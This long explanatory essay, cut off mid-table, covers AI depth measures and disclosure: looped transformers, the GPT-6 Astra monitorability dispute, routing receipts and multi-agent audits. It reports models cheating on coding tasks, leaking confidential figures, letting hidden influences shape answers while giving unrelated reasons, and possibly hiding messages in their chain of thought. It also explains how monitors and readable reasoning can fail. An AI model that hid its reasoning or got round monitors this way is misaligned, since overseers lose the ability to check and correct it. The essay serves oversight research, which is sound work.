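The rule excludes extra tokens that correspond to no human word, which one recent method gives a model to reason in. They look like text in a log, but the model didn't learn them from human writing, so every step of reasoning in them adds to the depth. A more deceptive design would translate the model's internal numbers into English paragraphs after each step and back into numbers before the next. An auditor would see fluent English, but the third condition rules this design out because the developer would have trained the model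 to encode the numbers in those paragraphs.

Gemma 3 1B has a depth of 1,954 by this method, less than half of the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues found. Both figures are for the same model and treat ordinary tokens as the readable points, so the difference comes from how the steps are counted. In this count, a multiplication and an addition can share one gate, two 16-bit numbers fit into one 32-bit slot, and much of the rescaling can run alongside other work. A short-range layer takes 73 steps, compared with 169 in the earlier count.

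A figure of 1,954 from one company and 4,490 from another could therefore describe the same model. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that developers who keep their designs secret report their model's depth as a multiple of a publicly known model's depth, using the same method and the same amount of optimisation for both.

For a standard transformer they give an approximate formula:

NLS depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ hidden size⌉ + ⌈log₂ sequence length⌉ + 17)

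The hidden size is the length of the list of numbers for each token (D in the table above), and the brackets mean "round up". Each layer contains four long sums whose length depends on the hidden size and one that runs over all the earlier tokens. Shorter operations account for the 17. The formula assumes that every layer can use all the preceding text and has typical internal proportions. For Gemma 3 1B it gives 1,976, close to the detailed count.

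A hypothetical model has 60 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 and a maximum text length of 131,072 tokens. Since 8,192 is 2¹³ and 131,072 is 2¹⁷, each layer adds 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps, and the model's depth is 60 × 86 = 5,160. Doubling the text length would add 60 steps, and doubling the hidden size would add 240.

If the developer runs the same 60 layers twice for each token, the depth doubles to 10,320. If the model instead takes 1,000 latent steps before writing anything, the depth is 1,000 × 5,160, or about 5.2 million.

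For comparison, Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with a written chain of thought whose NLS depth exceeds 17,000. Depth among open models has also grown slowly, roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters in use. If that pattern holds and developers keep multiplying their training computation by five each year, depth will grow by about 22 percent a year and double every three to four years. A second loop doubles depth at once, and the 1,000 latent steps would make the invented model about 300 times as deep as the deepest open one.

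A doubling of depth can still matter, even though latent reasoning is so much worse. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, by Merrill and Sabharwal, proves that a transformer whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the maximum text length can solve two important problems on any text up to that length. However, a depth figure doesn't show how much a particular model gains from a second loop.

### Loops and the shared cache

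A model with recurrent depth, or a "looped" model, runs the same layers more than once. Nanbeige, Raschka's example, runs 22 layers twice, so it has the same depth as an ordinary model with 44 layers of the same size. Likewise, replacing 120 layers with two rounds of 60 adds no depth. Readers therefore learn very little from a disclosure that a model is looped unless it also gives the number of layers and the number of loops. Some looped models can vary the number of loops from one token to the next. For these, Sheffield and colleagues consider the maximum used in practice the most important figure.

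People commonly argue that looping is a limited worry. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post prompted by the dispute over OpenAI's model, a looped transformer has no hidden state that keeps building up over a whole answer. Extra loops also presumably stop helping after some point. On this view, a model with ten loops is only ten times as deep as one pass through its layers.

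Whether this is right depends on how the model's cache is organized, which few disclosures would mention. The cache stores numbers from earlier tokens so that the model needn't recompute them for each new token. In the simplest looped design, every loop has its own section of the cache. When the model runs loop 1 for a new token, it looks up what loop 1 produced for the earlier tokens, and likewise for every other loop. Information from a late loop can therefore reach an early one only through a written token.

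But separate sections use a lot of memory, so a designer may have loops share them. Suppose a model has ten loops and only five sections, so that loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 stored. For the next token, loop 1 reads what loop 6 stored for the previous token. That result passes through loops 2 to 6, and loop 6 stores it where loop 1 will read it for the following token. The unread chain grows by several loops with every token. After 1,000 tokens it can run through thousands of loops, even though each token has only ten. The model must still produce tokens to extend the chain, but they could be filler.

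Sheffield and colleagues accept this objection. Redwood's original post treated looping as multiplying depth by the number of loops. The November 2026 version adds that a cache shared between loops would make depth grow in proportion to the number of tokens. Such a design is therefore much closer to a latent chain of thought than to Nanbeige, and a depth figure for "one token" can be correct but badly misleading. The definition requires the longest unread path anywhere in the answer, and a developer who reports less than that should label it clearly.

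### Where the figure misleads

How much depends on the choice of readable points is clearest in DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model that Google DeepMind released in June 2026. Between revisions it passes along a draft and also, for each position in the draft, a list of numbers that people can't read directly. Engels and colleagues calculated its depth both ways. If nobody can read what passes between revisions, the depth over the maximum of 48 revisions is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If people can read it, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times. (The model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so the larger figure would normally be about a third as high.)

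They then gathered evidence for the smaller figure. When they reduced the lists of numbers to the few tokens the model rated most likely at each position, its scores on coding, mathematics and science tests stayed the same. Most of these tokens were early guesses at the final text or at nearby words. Even at the first revisions, more than 85 percent were guesses of this kind.

This is decent evidence, though Engels and colleagues say it isn't conclusive. In one trial, they asked the model to continue a series in which each number depends on the ones before it, and to replace every final digit 3 with "Gold". Sometimes the model wrote the 3, used it to work out the next numbers, and then replaced it. Someone who read only the finished text would not see the digit the calculation relied on.

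Under Redwood's rule, DiffusionGemma counts as a high-depth design whatever the results of such experiments, because the lists of numbers aren't tokens with meanings learned from human writing. The two definitions also differ on a method that feeds the model a weighted blend of several likely tokens instead of a single token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still call the blend readable, but Sheffield and colleagues would not. For a model that reasons in 1,000 such blends, the choice of definition changes the depth by a factor of about 1,000. For designs like these, a depth figure is nearly useless without a list of what was treated as readable.

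NLS depth has a different weakness for ordinary models, because it doesn't change when later training garbles the chain of thought. It also doesn't change if a developer trains the model to do in one forward pass what used to take several written steps, although less of the reasoning then appears as text. Redwood's researchers chose this deliberately, partly because they worry that counting only clean English as readable would give developers a reason to train the chain of thought to look that way, which could make it a less accurate record of the model's reasoning. The choice is defensible, but it lets a company truthfully report an unchanged depth for a model whose written reasoning has become useless.

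Distillation can also give a model habits that its depth would not reveal. A shallow model trained on the outputs of a very deep one may learn to do things it could not have learned alone, such as hiding messages in its chain of thought. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that developers disclose when they train shallower models on the outputs of deep ones.

The figure can also be too high. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, each of the 61 layers runs a small balancing routine twice, and each run adds 100 steps. The resulting 12,200 steps are the largest part of the model's NLS depth. But the routine handles just 16 numbers at a time and has no trained parameters, so it can't be doing any meaningful reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. They think a company with such a model could defend a lower figure by disclosing how much arithmetic the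 routine does and how many trained parameters it uses, without revealing the rest of the design.

Kimi-K3, another Chinese model, is harder to assess because it uses a form of attention that processes text partly in sequence, which gives it more depth per layer than a standard transformer. The researchers think this extra depth is somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth from additional layers, and they have no formula for how much less.

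The measure has a different limit when a system has several agents. If the five agents in Version B of the benefits system exchange only text, the system's opaque serial depth is that of one agent's forward pass, the same as for a single agent working alone. This follows from the definition, under which work done in parallel adds no depth. If the agents instead pass one another internal numbers, the depth is the length of the longest chain through all of them, which can be much greater.

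The length of the longest latent chain can miss an important change when each agent is already very deep. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that all reason in long latent chains and send each other text. If it lets them send internal numbers instead, the longest chain may hardly change, but the agents can now do one large computation together that nobody can read, rather than 1,000 separate ones. Sheffield and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, the total arithmetic that any group of models can do together without communicating through readable text. They note that once a company has built deep recurrent models, connecting them in this way may be very easy.

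### Using a published depth figure

So far companies have mostly given hints, such as a remark by OpenAI's chief scientist that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Redwood has proposed that developers report depth routinely. To be useful to outsiders, a report would have to state the method, the reference model, the length of text, the maximum number of loops or latent steps, what counted as readable, and whether anything other than text passes between loops, sessions or agents.

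The disclosure can be short. For the invented model with 60 layers and two loops, the developer could write: "NLS depth is about 1.9 times that of Gemma 3 27B, using the same approximate formula for both. This covers a whole answer at the maximum text length, with two loops per token. Each loop has its own cache. Stored memory and messages between agents are always text." This would not reveal how the developer trained the model or what is in its parameters.

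If the vendor of the benefits system publishes that statement and it is true, the agency can conclude that the model must have written down part of any chain of dependent steps longer than the stated depth. It can't conclude that the model did any hidden reasoning, because a high limit isn't evidence that the model came near it. The figure also doesn't show that the text accurately describes the model's reasoning, or that it includes every chain shorter than the limit.

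The depth limit of 10,320 is also looser than it sounds, because most of those steps add up long lists of numbers inside the layers. Nobody knows how to convert them into steps a case handler would recognise, such as counting weeks of insured work, so we can't tell from the limit whether the model would need to write out that count.

The figure is more useful for noticing change. If the vendor replaces its model with one that has 1.2 times the depth, the agency's auditors can carry on much as before, though they should still repeat their tests. If the new model has 300 times the depth, the argument that long reasoning has to show up in the text no longer holds, and the auditors should stop treating a clean chain of thought as reassurance until the vendor has shown some other way to find out what the model is doing.

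## What outsiders could tell about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI disclosed one fact about the depth of GPT-6 Astra, in a social media post shortly before it released the model. It also published detailed test results, so outside researchers could compare that fact with how the model behaved. They learned a fair amount, but they still can't tell how much the design affected the results.

### From the leak to the essay

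On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* first reported that a technique behind Astra's performance would also make the model reveal less of its "thinking". The technique was recurrent depth. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) quotes parts of the story. The story's source was a person with knowledge of Astra's development. The reporter, Amir Efrati, added that the limitation wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself. The larger worry was that developers would push the technique further.

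Much of the first reaction was less measured. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", a line that Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, quoted two days later. ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in numbers that people can't read.)

About four hours after the story appeared, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X that "the depth of the computation graph" for OpenAI's "present frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He said he wanted to prevent a race towards unmonitorable models "kicked off by confused reporting". He also conceded that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting harder, for reasons he said didn't depend on architecture.

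Some critics changed their minds at once. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had said the report was very bad if true, but he called Pachocki's clarification "great news" because the increase in depth seemed to be minor.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later, Pachocki gave his explanation for this in *An Alien Mind* (2026).

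### What OpenAI said about the design

Apart from the comparison with GPT-4, outsiders have had only fragments of information. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that OpenAI had looped only part of the model's internal architecture, and that company researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI would neither confirm nor deny any of the reporting. The system card's section on data and training describes the training in general terms and does not give the number of layers or loops.

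Two other employees made statements that at first seem to deny the whole story. Micah Carroll said the belief that OpenAI was using neuralese models was false. Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 position paper on monitorability, wrote that the day a leading lab trains a "recurrent" model at full scale would be among the darkest in AI so far, and that "this day is not today".

These statements can be true of a model with recurrent depth. Korbak presumably used "recurrent" to mean a network that passes a hidden state from each token to the next, not a looped transformer. A reader who didn't know the word has both meanings would conclude that either Korbak or The Information was wrong. A developer can avoid this confusion by describing the mechanism instead of naming it.

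### What "within a factor of two" rules out

Pachocki's statement describes Astra's depth relative to GPT-4's, which OpenAI has never published. The statement still rules out the worst fears, at least on its natural reading, such as a model that takes 1,000 latent steps before writing a word. That model would be hundreds of times as deep as GPT-4, so nobody could honestly describe it as Pachocki described Astra.

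The statement doesn't give the number of loops. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, to take an illustrative number, and layers were a fair measure of depth, Astra could have up to 200 layers' worth of computation per token. OpenAI could reach that total by running 100 layers twice, 50 layers four times, or 40 layers once and another 20 layers eight times. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that there are three or four loops. Its reasoning is that a single pass through Astra is probably at least half as deep as GPT-4, and the total is at most twice as deep, which allows at most four passes. This is sensible, but it assumes that the whole model loops, and Kahn's report suggests otherwise.

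A second gap is that Pachocki didn't specify whether he counted depth per token or over a whole answer, as Baert (2026) points out in *Recurrent kv cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*. If Astra's loops share a cache, the depth per token could be small while the depth over the whole answer grows with every token. One commenter replied that OpenAI's statements would then "border on outright lies". That seems fair, because most readers would take "the depth of the computation graph" to include the longest path. OpenAI could have settled the question by adding a clause that said which depth it meant.

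Greenblatt raised a different problem, that the figure might describe an adjustable setting. OpenAI could have trained Astra to work with many loops and then released it with few, leaving a "dial" it could turn up later. Nobody can add layers to an ordinary transformer without retraining it, but some looped models can run more loops after training. Huginn, an academic model with 3.5 billion parameters, was trained with an average of 32 loops and could use 64 afterwards.

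However, two other looped models used far fewer loops. Ouro used four, and Loopie, the largest to date at 20 billion parameters, used two. This is mild evidence that very deep looping isn't worthwhile, but the figures come from an AI-written summary that the post's author requested, and they may not apply to a model of Astra's size.

It is also unclear whether a factor of two is small. Geoffrey Irving asked experts in circuit complexity about such arguments and reported their view that a depth limit has to be very low to be of much use. He called a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". Experiments on open-weight models also suggest that a model needs only about 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of problem it can solve without writing anything down. At that rate, doubling the layers would make that length about six times as great. The researchers weren't very confident in the 1.3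 figure, and repeating old layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

Finally, the statement compares Astra with GPT-4, while the system card compares it with Sol. Pachocki's "present frontier models" presumably included Sol. If Sol had half GPT-4's depth and Astra had twice GPT-4's depth, both would be within the stated range, but Astra would be four times as deep as Sol. The statement is consistent with a gap that large, though nothing suggests that there is one.

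### What the tests found

In OpenAI's main tests, Astra does a task and a second model, here Sol, monitors it by answering a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer or whether it cheated on a coding problem. The monitor sees the chain of thought, the actions and final output, or everything. OpenAI scores the monitor on how often it catches the behaviour and how often it correctly finds none.

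Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning, though the gap narrowed when Astra wrote more. Monitors that saw everything also did significantly worse for most output lengths, while those that saw only actions and outputs did better. OpenAI plots the aggregate scores but describes the differences in words, so readers have to estimate their size from the graphs.

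Most of the drop comes from Astra writing less, and sometimes nothing or almost nothing. At medium effort, its reasoning is much shorter than Sol's, and it scores lower on almost every set of tasks. On three sets, the gap largely closes when both models write longer reasoning of similar length.

The gap doesn't close on a set of health questions called Patient Opinion. There, OpenAI changed the material in a controlled way, which shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason. The benefits agency should worry about this result more than the averages, because a foreign address could influence a decision in the same way while the chain of thought mentions only weeks. Oddly, Astra's final answers to these questions acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did, so an agency that kept only the chain of thought would miss those acknowledgments.

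Some of Astra's better scores on actions mean little. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Astra scored as easier to monitor because it hid them more clumsily.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra separately, and OpenAI summarises the institute's findings in the card. One test measured the model's time horizon on competition maths without a chain of thought. This is the time a person would need to solve problems that the model solves half the time.

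| UK AI Security Institute test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Maths time horizon without a chain of thought | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Samples in which the model obeyed an instruction about how to write its chain of thought | 48% | 93% |

The second test measures "controllability", which is how well a model can shape its reasoning text on request. A high score is bad for monitoring because a model with this ability could also leave things out of the text. Astra's control weakened considerably over longer stretches of reasoning.

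The institute found that Astra's raw reasoning was compressed but generally understandable, though it had more phrases of unclear meaning than before. It also found that reasoning summaries were often missing, in up to 80 percent of cases on long simulated cyber tasks, which would have left customers who see only summaries with nothing to read.

The institute had little time and did not complete tests of Astra working as an agent. It made no claim about the model's overall monitorability, and it warned that Astra might have seen some of the maths problems in training, which would inflate the 30.9-minute figure. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an independent analysis, uses several rough methods to reach a similar rough guess of 15 to 40 minutes, within a wider range of eight minutes to an hour.

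Baert tried to measure long chains of dependent steps more directly. Each problem starts with a few numbers and changes them one step at a time. The model must reply with only the final value, and Baert checked that Astra had used no reasoning tokens. The chains Astra could complete half the time were about four times as long as Sol's and seven times as long as GPT-4's. Astra guessed some results using statistical shortcuts, so Baert wrote stricter versions that defeat the obvious ones. All the models scored lower on these, but Astra still beat the rest by a factor of about three.

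If Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, depth alone doesn't obviously explain a sevenfold gain. Astra may make better use of its depth, since better training can teach a model to do more in each pass. Or Pachocki's measure of depth may leave something out. Baert's test can't distinguish these possibilities, but it shows that a depth ratio is a poor guide to how much a model can work out unseen.

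### The dispute over causes

Pachocki gives three reasons for the decline, none involving architecture. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools. OpenAI tries to supervise what a model does while leaving its reasoning alone, but it has to supervise many of these exchanges, which makes the two harder to separate. Second, models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, improved pretraining has made them much smarter even when they don't write their reasoning down.

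The last of these explanations, that stronger models need less scratch work, is the simplest. A case handler with ten years' experience may not need to write out the weeks either. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, is also cautious about blaming the design. He calls the accounts of Astra's architecture rumours and asks "how (or rather, if)" looping relates to hidden chains of thought.

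OpenAI's published evidence is narrower than Pachocki's claim. In the card, the company is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain the rise in controllability, which is only one part of the problem. It found that controllability rose during reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models, alongside the ability to work without a chain of thought. This doesn't explain why that ability rose, and extra depth is one possible cause. Korbak went further, writing that OpenAI believed the whole drop in monitorability came from a jump in intelligence, not from architecture or direct training pressure on the chain of thought. He didn't publish a comparison that would let outsiders check this.

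Mowshowitz accepts that greater capability explains much of the decline but doubts that it explains all of it. Astra's general ability would have led him to expect a time horizon of five to nine minutes, not 30. He also notes that OpenAI's research in March had found that reinforcement learning reduces controllability, so something had changed. The possible causes he names include looping, accidental training pressure on the chain of thought (which he says happened at Anthropic), and training data that now contains many discussions of how labs monitor their models. He hopes OpenAI is wrong, since a developer can undo a bad design choice more easily than it can stop models getting smarter.

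The case that architecture caused Astra's decline comes mainly from Redwood Research. A week after the card's release, its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) warned that designs with unreadable recurrence could rapidly make models much harder to monitor. The warning was general, and Redwood didn't claim to have shown that looping caused the decline.

The institute's figures imply that the time horizon grew 8.6-fold between Sol and Astra. If multiplying the number of layers by 1.3 doubles the horizon, a model about 2.3 times as deep as Sol would account for all of that growth, and Pachocki's statement is consistent with such a model. But this calculation takes a shaky relationship for ordinary layers and applies it to loops. It also attributes none of the growth to better training, which surely contributed. OpenAI can run comparisons that outsiders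 can't, so its confidence deserves some weight. On the public evidence, capability gains explain part of the decline, but outsiders can't tell how much of the rest looping explains.

Several critics worried mainly about the precedent. Kahn found experts who didn't think looping had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor, but who feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wasn't too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but thought a slide towards large numbers of loops would be very bad.

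In their paper, Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki, asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability, but didn't set a maximum depth. A company could therefore add loops, keep their number low and reasonably say that it had done what they asked. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, overstated what the industry had agreed when he wrote, before Pachocki's reply, that OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few "redlines".

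### Facts that would settle it

OpenAI could resolve much of the dispute without publishing the model's design.

| Missing fact | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Depth of Astra and Sol by one method, over a whole answer | If the two are about equal, extra depth didn't cause the drop. If Astra is two or three times as deep, it could have. |
| Monitorability of two similar models, one looped and one not | Whether looping matters, and by how much. This is the most direct test. |
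| Ability without a chain of thought before and after reinforcement learning | Whether the gain came from pretraining, as Pachocki suggests, or from later training. |
| The most loops at which Astra still improves | Whether OpenAI has a "dial" it could turn up. |

Redwood proposes another comparison that doesn't require any architectural detail. A company would measure how much a new method improves the model's performance without a chain of thought and how much it improves overall performance, then check whether the two rose together as they usually did in past models. If performance without a chain of thought rose far more than that trend, greater intelligence alone is a less convincing explanation. Mowshowitz's estimate of five to nine minutes is an informal version of this test, and a proper one would need harder problems that Astra hadn't seen.

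Redwood wants the figures to cover internal models too, including research prototypes at least as capable as the best public models from six months earlier. This would address a gap in Pachocki's wording, since "present frontier models" may not include a much deeper prototype that OpenAI is still developing.

### What OpenAI and its rivals have published since

According to Kahn, Pachocki said OpenAI would share more details of Astra's architecture, but his essay contained none. By 20 October, OpenAI had updated the system card on three dates, to clarify its alignment tests, correct health scores and add sections on other products. None of the updates in its change log concerned the architecture.

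Neither Anthropic nor Google appears to have made a comparable statement about the depth of its closed models. In April 2026, Tech Newsday's *Open-source project proposes loop-based architecture for Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* (2026) covered an attempt to reconstruct that model's unpublished design. The project proposed that Mythos also loops its layers, but this was a hypothesis for others to test. Baert tried to run the arithmetic problems on two other Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, but the requests were blocked with a notice that they seemed to violate Anthropic's terms on reverse engineering. Outsiders therefore know less about Claude's depth than about Astra's, even though OpenAI drew the criticism.

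## Describing the routing, the agents and who decides

Only OpenAI can say how Astra's layers loop, but any company that runs an AI system can log much of what happens around the model. A disclosure can trace a request through the system by stating which model the user asked for, which one answered, what material it was given and, if there were several agents, how their answers were combined. A fact belongs in the description if leaving it out would lead readers to a wrong conclusion.

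### The model requested and the model that answered

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the name covered several models. Fortune (2025) reported that a router in ChatGPT chose among them, replacing a menu that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a "very confusing mess". According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the router based its choice on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Once a user reached a usage limit, a smaller "mini" version took over.

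OpenAI had therefore disclosed the design reasonably well, but users lacked a clear record of each answer, so someone who got a poor reply couldn't easily tell whether it came from the strongest model or a mini one. OpenAI also kept training the router on signals such as when users switched models, so the same question could go to a different model a month later even if none of the models had changed.

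Later that August, OpenAI brought back manual modes and, according to The Decoder, let users see which model had answered by hovering over the "Regenerate" button. In September it began testing another kind of routing, which moved individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a different model. Willison (2025) reproduced a statement in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked". TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* described the switches as hard to notice and impossible to turn off. Disclosure on request is weak because a user who doesn't notice a switch has no reason to ask about it, and a claimant who reads a printout months later can't ask.

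In December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for free users and those on its cheapest plan, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reported. By then, the models were doing some of the router's work. OpenAI's notes on GPT-5.1, which Willison (2025) quoted in November, describe an "Instant" model that decides when to think before responding. Readers can't tell from such a model's exact name whether it reasoned at length or answered at once. A disclosure needs to include the effort setting and, ideally, the number of reasoning tokens the model used.

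Current labels are better but still need some interpretation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, selecting GPT-6 gives a user GPT-6 Sol at every thinking level except Pro, which runs on GPT-6 Astra. "Latest" can mean GPT-6.2 or GPT-6, depending on which menu the user has. A subscriber on the $200 plan who reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro moves automatically to GPT-5.6 at medium effort, which changes both the model and the effort level. If an agency writes "GPT-6" in its disclosure, outsiders may look up the test results for Astra when its staff used Sol.

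Anthropic labels switches more directly. Its Claude Fable models run safety checks on every request and can pass a blocked request to a less capable Opus model. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that app users then see a notice, and that the answer is labeled with the model that wrote it. The checks cover files and search results as well as the user's own words, so a claim file containing a virologist's job description could conceivably trigger one, although the case handler had asked only about weeks of work.

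When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that more than 95 percent of sessions involved no such fallback. That figure is useful for someone choosing a product, but a claimant can't use it to find out which model handled their file.

Vendors who build on Anthropic's models must enable the fallback themselves. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn that a vendor who logs only the requested model will record the wrong model whenever a fallback occurs. After one fallback, later turns in the conversation may go straight to the substitute, and those replies contain no marker of a switch, so the vendor has to check the usage record that comes with each reply.

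Naming the correct model can still mislead users. According to Willison (2026), Fable 5's system card described a safeguard that would detect requests about developing frontier language models and "limit effectiveness" without notifying the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible. A user who knew only that Fable had answered would have taken a deliberately weakened reply for the best the model could do. Disclosures therefore need a separate entry for safety interventions.

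### The route receipt, field by field

The route receipt that Schmalbach proposed in May 2026 has a field for each of these facts. The right-hand column below lists the mistake a reader might make if that field were missing.

| Field | What it records | Likely mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers and time (required) | Which request the receipt belongs to | Taking a record of another run for this one |
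| Type of model name (required) | Fixed version, moving name, router or unknown | Assuming the name still means the model the agency tested |
| Requested and served model | The name the customer used and the version that ran | Assuming they match |
| Service tier | The capacity the customer requested and got | Blaming the model for slow replies |
| Effort | The level requested, and whether the model finished, ran out of budget or got less | Assuming the model worked as hard as the user asked |
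| Tools | Tools allowed and used, with references to results | Assuming the system looked up the current rule |
| Context | Whether software cut the input, and how many items it retrieved | Assuming the model had the whole file |
| Fallback (required) | Whether a substitute stepped in, and why | Assuming the first choice answered |
| Safety (required) | Whether a safeguard intervened, and any visible effect | Taking a restricted answer for the model's best |
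| Region (required) | The broad area where processing took place | Assuming the data stayed where the contract requires |
| Provider chain | Each company and model that handled the request | Assuming one company did everything |
| Completion (required) | Whether the answer is complete or something cut it short | Taking a fragment for a conclusion |
| Retention class | How the operator classes the record for storage | Expecting a record to exist at an appeal |
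| Redactions (required) | Which fields the provider has hidden, and why | Reading a blank as "nothing happened" |

Schmalbach also wants receipts to record what did not happen. Entries such as "no fallback" and "no web search" each rule out a possible explanation when someone later investigates a wrong answer.

The receipt deliberately leaves out the chain of thought, the router's scoring formulas, the thresholds that trigger safeguards, and the layout of the provider's infrastructure. Schmalbach argues that vendors have legitimate reasons to protect some of this, and that a demand to publish everything would fail. These omissions seem right for a receipt, because a reader can learn which model answered without learning how the router ranks models, and no receipt could solve the problems that the chain of thought raises.

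Some of the other gaps are harder to defend. The served model is an optional field, so a provider could issue a valid receipt that lists "moving name" and "fallback unknown" but no model. An agency that buys a system for decisions about people should require in the contract that receipts include the served model, effort, tools and context.

The receipt also has no standard fields for how many times the system ran the question before choosing an answer or for the version of the vendor's own instructions to the model. Providers can add both as extensions. The number of runs already matters in practice because OpenAI's GPT-5 system card mentions a ChatGPT setting that runs several lines of computation in parallel.

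Schmalbach illustrates the receipt with Northstar, a fictional company that summarises contracts for lawyers. One summary presents an obligation as unconditional although the contract contains an exception. Without a receipt, the engineers would have to consider a changed model, a substitute model, a failed search and several other causes. The receipt shows that no fallback occurred and that Northstar got the capacity it paid for. It also shows that the model name "contract-pro-latest" now refers to an April version, while Northstar had tested the March version. The engineers still have to check whether the search retrieved the exception, and run both versions on the same material, before they can blame the update.

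Schmalbach wrote the example to suit the proposal and didn't measure how often model names shift or fallbacks occur in practice. As an easy first step, Schmalbach suggests sending the same few prompts to each platform over several months and logging which version answers.

### What to state about several agents

Version B needs a receipt for every agent, because each one makes its own requests. Bricken and colleagues explain that when a safeguard blocks one agent in a group, only that agent moves to the fallback model. A system designed to run "five instances of the same model" can therefore use more than one model to produce a particular claim.

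In a system with five agents, perhaps only three answered the question, while one extracted dates from payslips and another wrote up the result. A reader given only the number may assume that all five answered it. The disclosure should list each agent's task and whether the instructions were identical. An agent told to look for grounds for refusal will probably find more of them than a neutral one, and a reader who sees only its vote can't allow for that.

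Whether five votes amount to five separate assessments depends partly on what each agent had read before it answered. The statement "each agent read the file" isn't specific enough. The vendor should state whether an agent could see the others' answers, reasons, stated confidence or a running count of votes, and whether it saw them before its first answer or only before revising it.

One sentence in the disclosure is enough to establish whether the agents exchange text or internal numbers. A log can hold the whole conversation if it is in text. When agents exchange internal numbers, most of the exchange is missing from the log, but readers may assume the log is complete. The longest chain of unwritten reasoning may then run through several agents.

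A description of the agents can easily overlook their memory. Agents in a long discussion often get a summary of the earlier messages, and the summary can omit an objection before the last agent answers. Some systems also carry notes from one case to the next. A claimant would assume that the agents considered only her file, and would want to know if they had also read notes on earlier refusals.

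Describing the aggregation rule as "majority vote" doesn't explain how the system handles ties and unreadable answers, whether a confident agent's vote counts for more, or who writes the final text. The writer matters because a model that turns four votes into a paragraph can introduce a reason that none of the four agents gave.

How much a reader can learn from the agents' agreement depends on the stopping rule. If the software keeps the agents talking until all five agree, every result it delivers will be unanimous, so the reader learns nothing about a particular claim from the fact that "all five agents agreed". The same statement is informative if the software always stops after two rounds, because the agents could still disagree at that point.

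Finally, the vendor should state whether the system keeps dissenting answers and the reasons for them. Without these, a case handler doesn't know which part of the claim to check by hand. First-round answers are also worth keeping because they show what each agent concluded before the others influenced it.

### An audit of agents that compete on confidence

In *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) propose a "trace-audit card", a standard form for one type of multi-agent system. In the version they studied at Argonne National Laboratory, three agents work on a problem. Each privately submits an answer and a confidence score from 1 to 100. Software gives the next turn to the most confident agent, which writes a message that all three can read. The design uses the score both to choose a speaker and to judge how likely the answer is to be right.

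The card must give the name and version of the procedure, the models, the number of agents and rounds, and who can see whose messages. It must also include the exact prompts or state explicitly that they are unavailable. Other required fields cover the confidence scale, the rule for choosing a speaker, what the speaker sees before writing, how the auditors decide that an answer is usable or that two answers are equivalent, and which problems they used.

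Three groups of measurements follow. The routing figures show how often the rule picks a correct answer when one is available. The calibration figures compare stated confidence with actual accuracy. Answers given with 80 percent confidence, for example, should be right about 80 percent of the time. The commitment figures show whether the chosen agent publicly gives the same answer it was chosen for.

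Every figure needs a stated denominator, because a vendor could truthfully advertise very different success rates for the same rule. On 4,181 olympiad maths problems, with three copies of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the rule picked a correct answer in 91 percent of the rounds where at least one agent had one, but in 50 percent of all rounds with a usable answer.

The choice of rule hardly mattered there. Picking the most confident agent, taking a majority vote and choosing at random all came within about a percentage point of one another, because the three copies were usually all right or all wrong. The results changed with a different model, Google's Gemma 4, and with biology questions:

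| Model and subject | Most confident agent | Random agent | Best possible choice | Change from private to public answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
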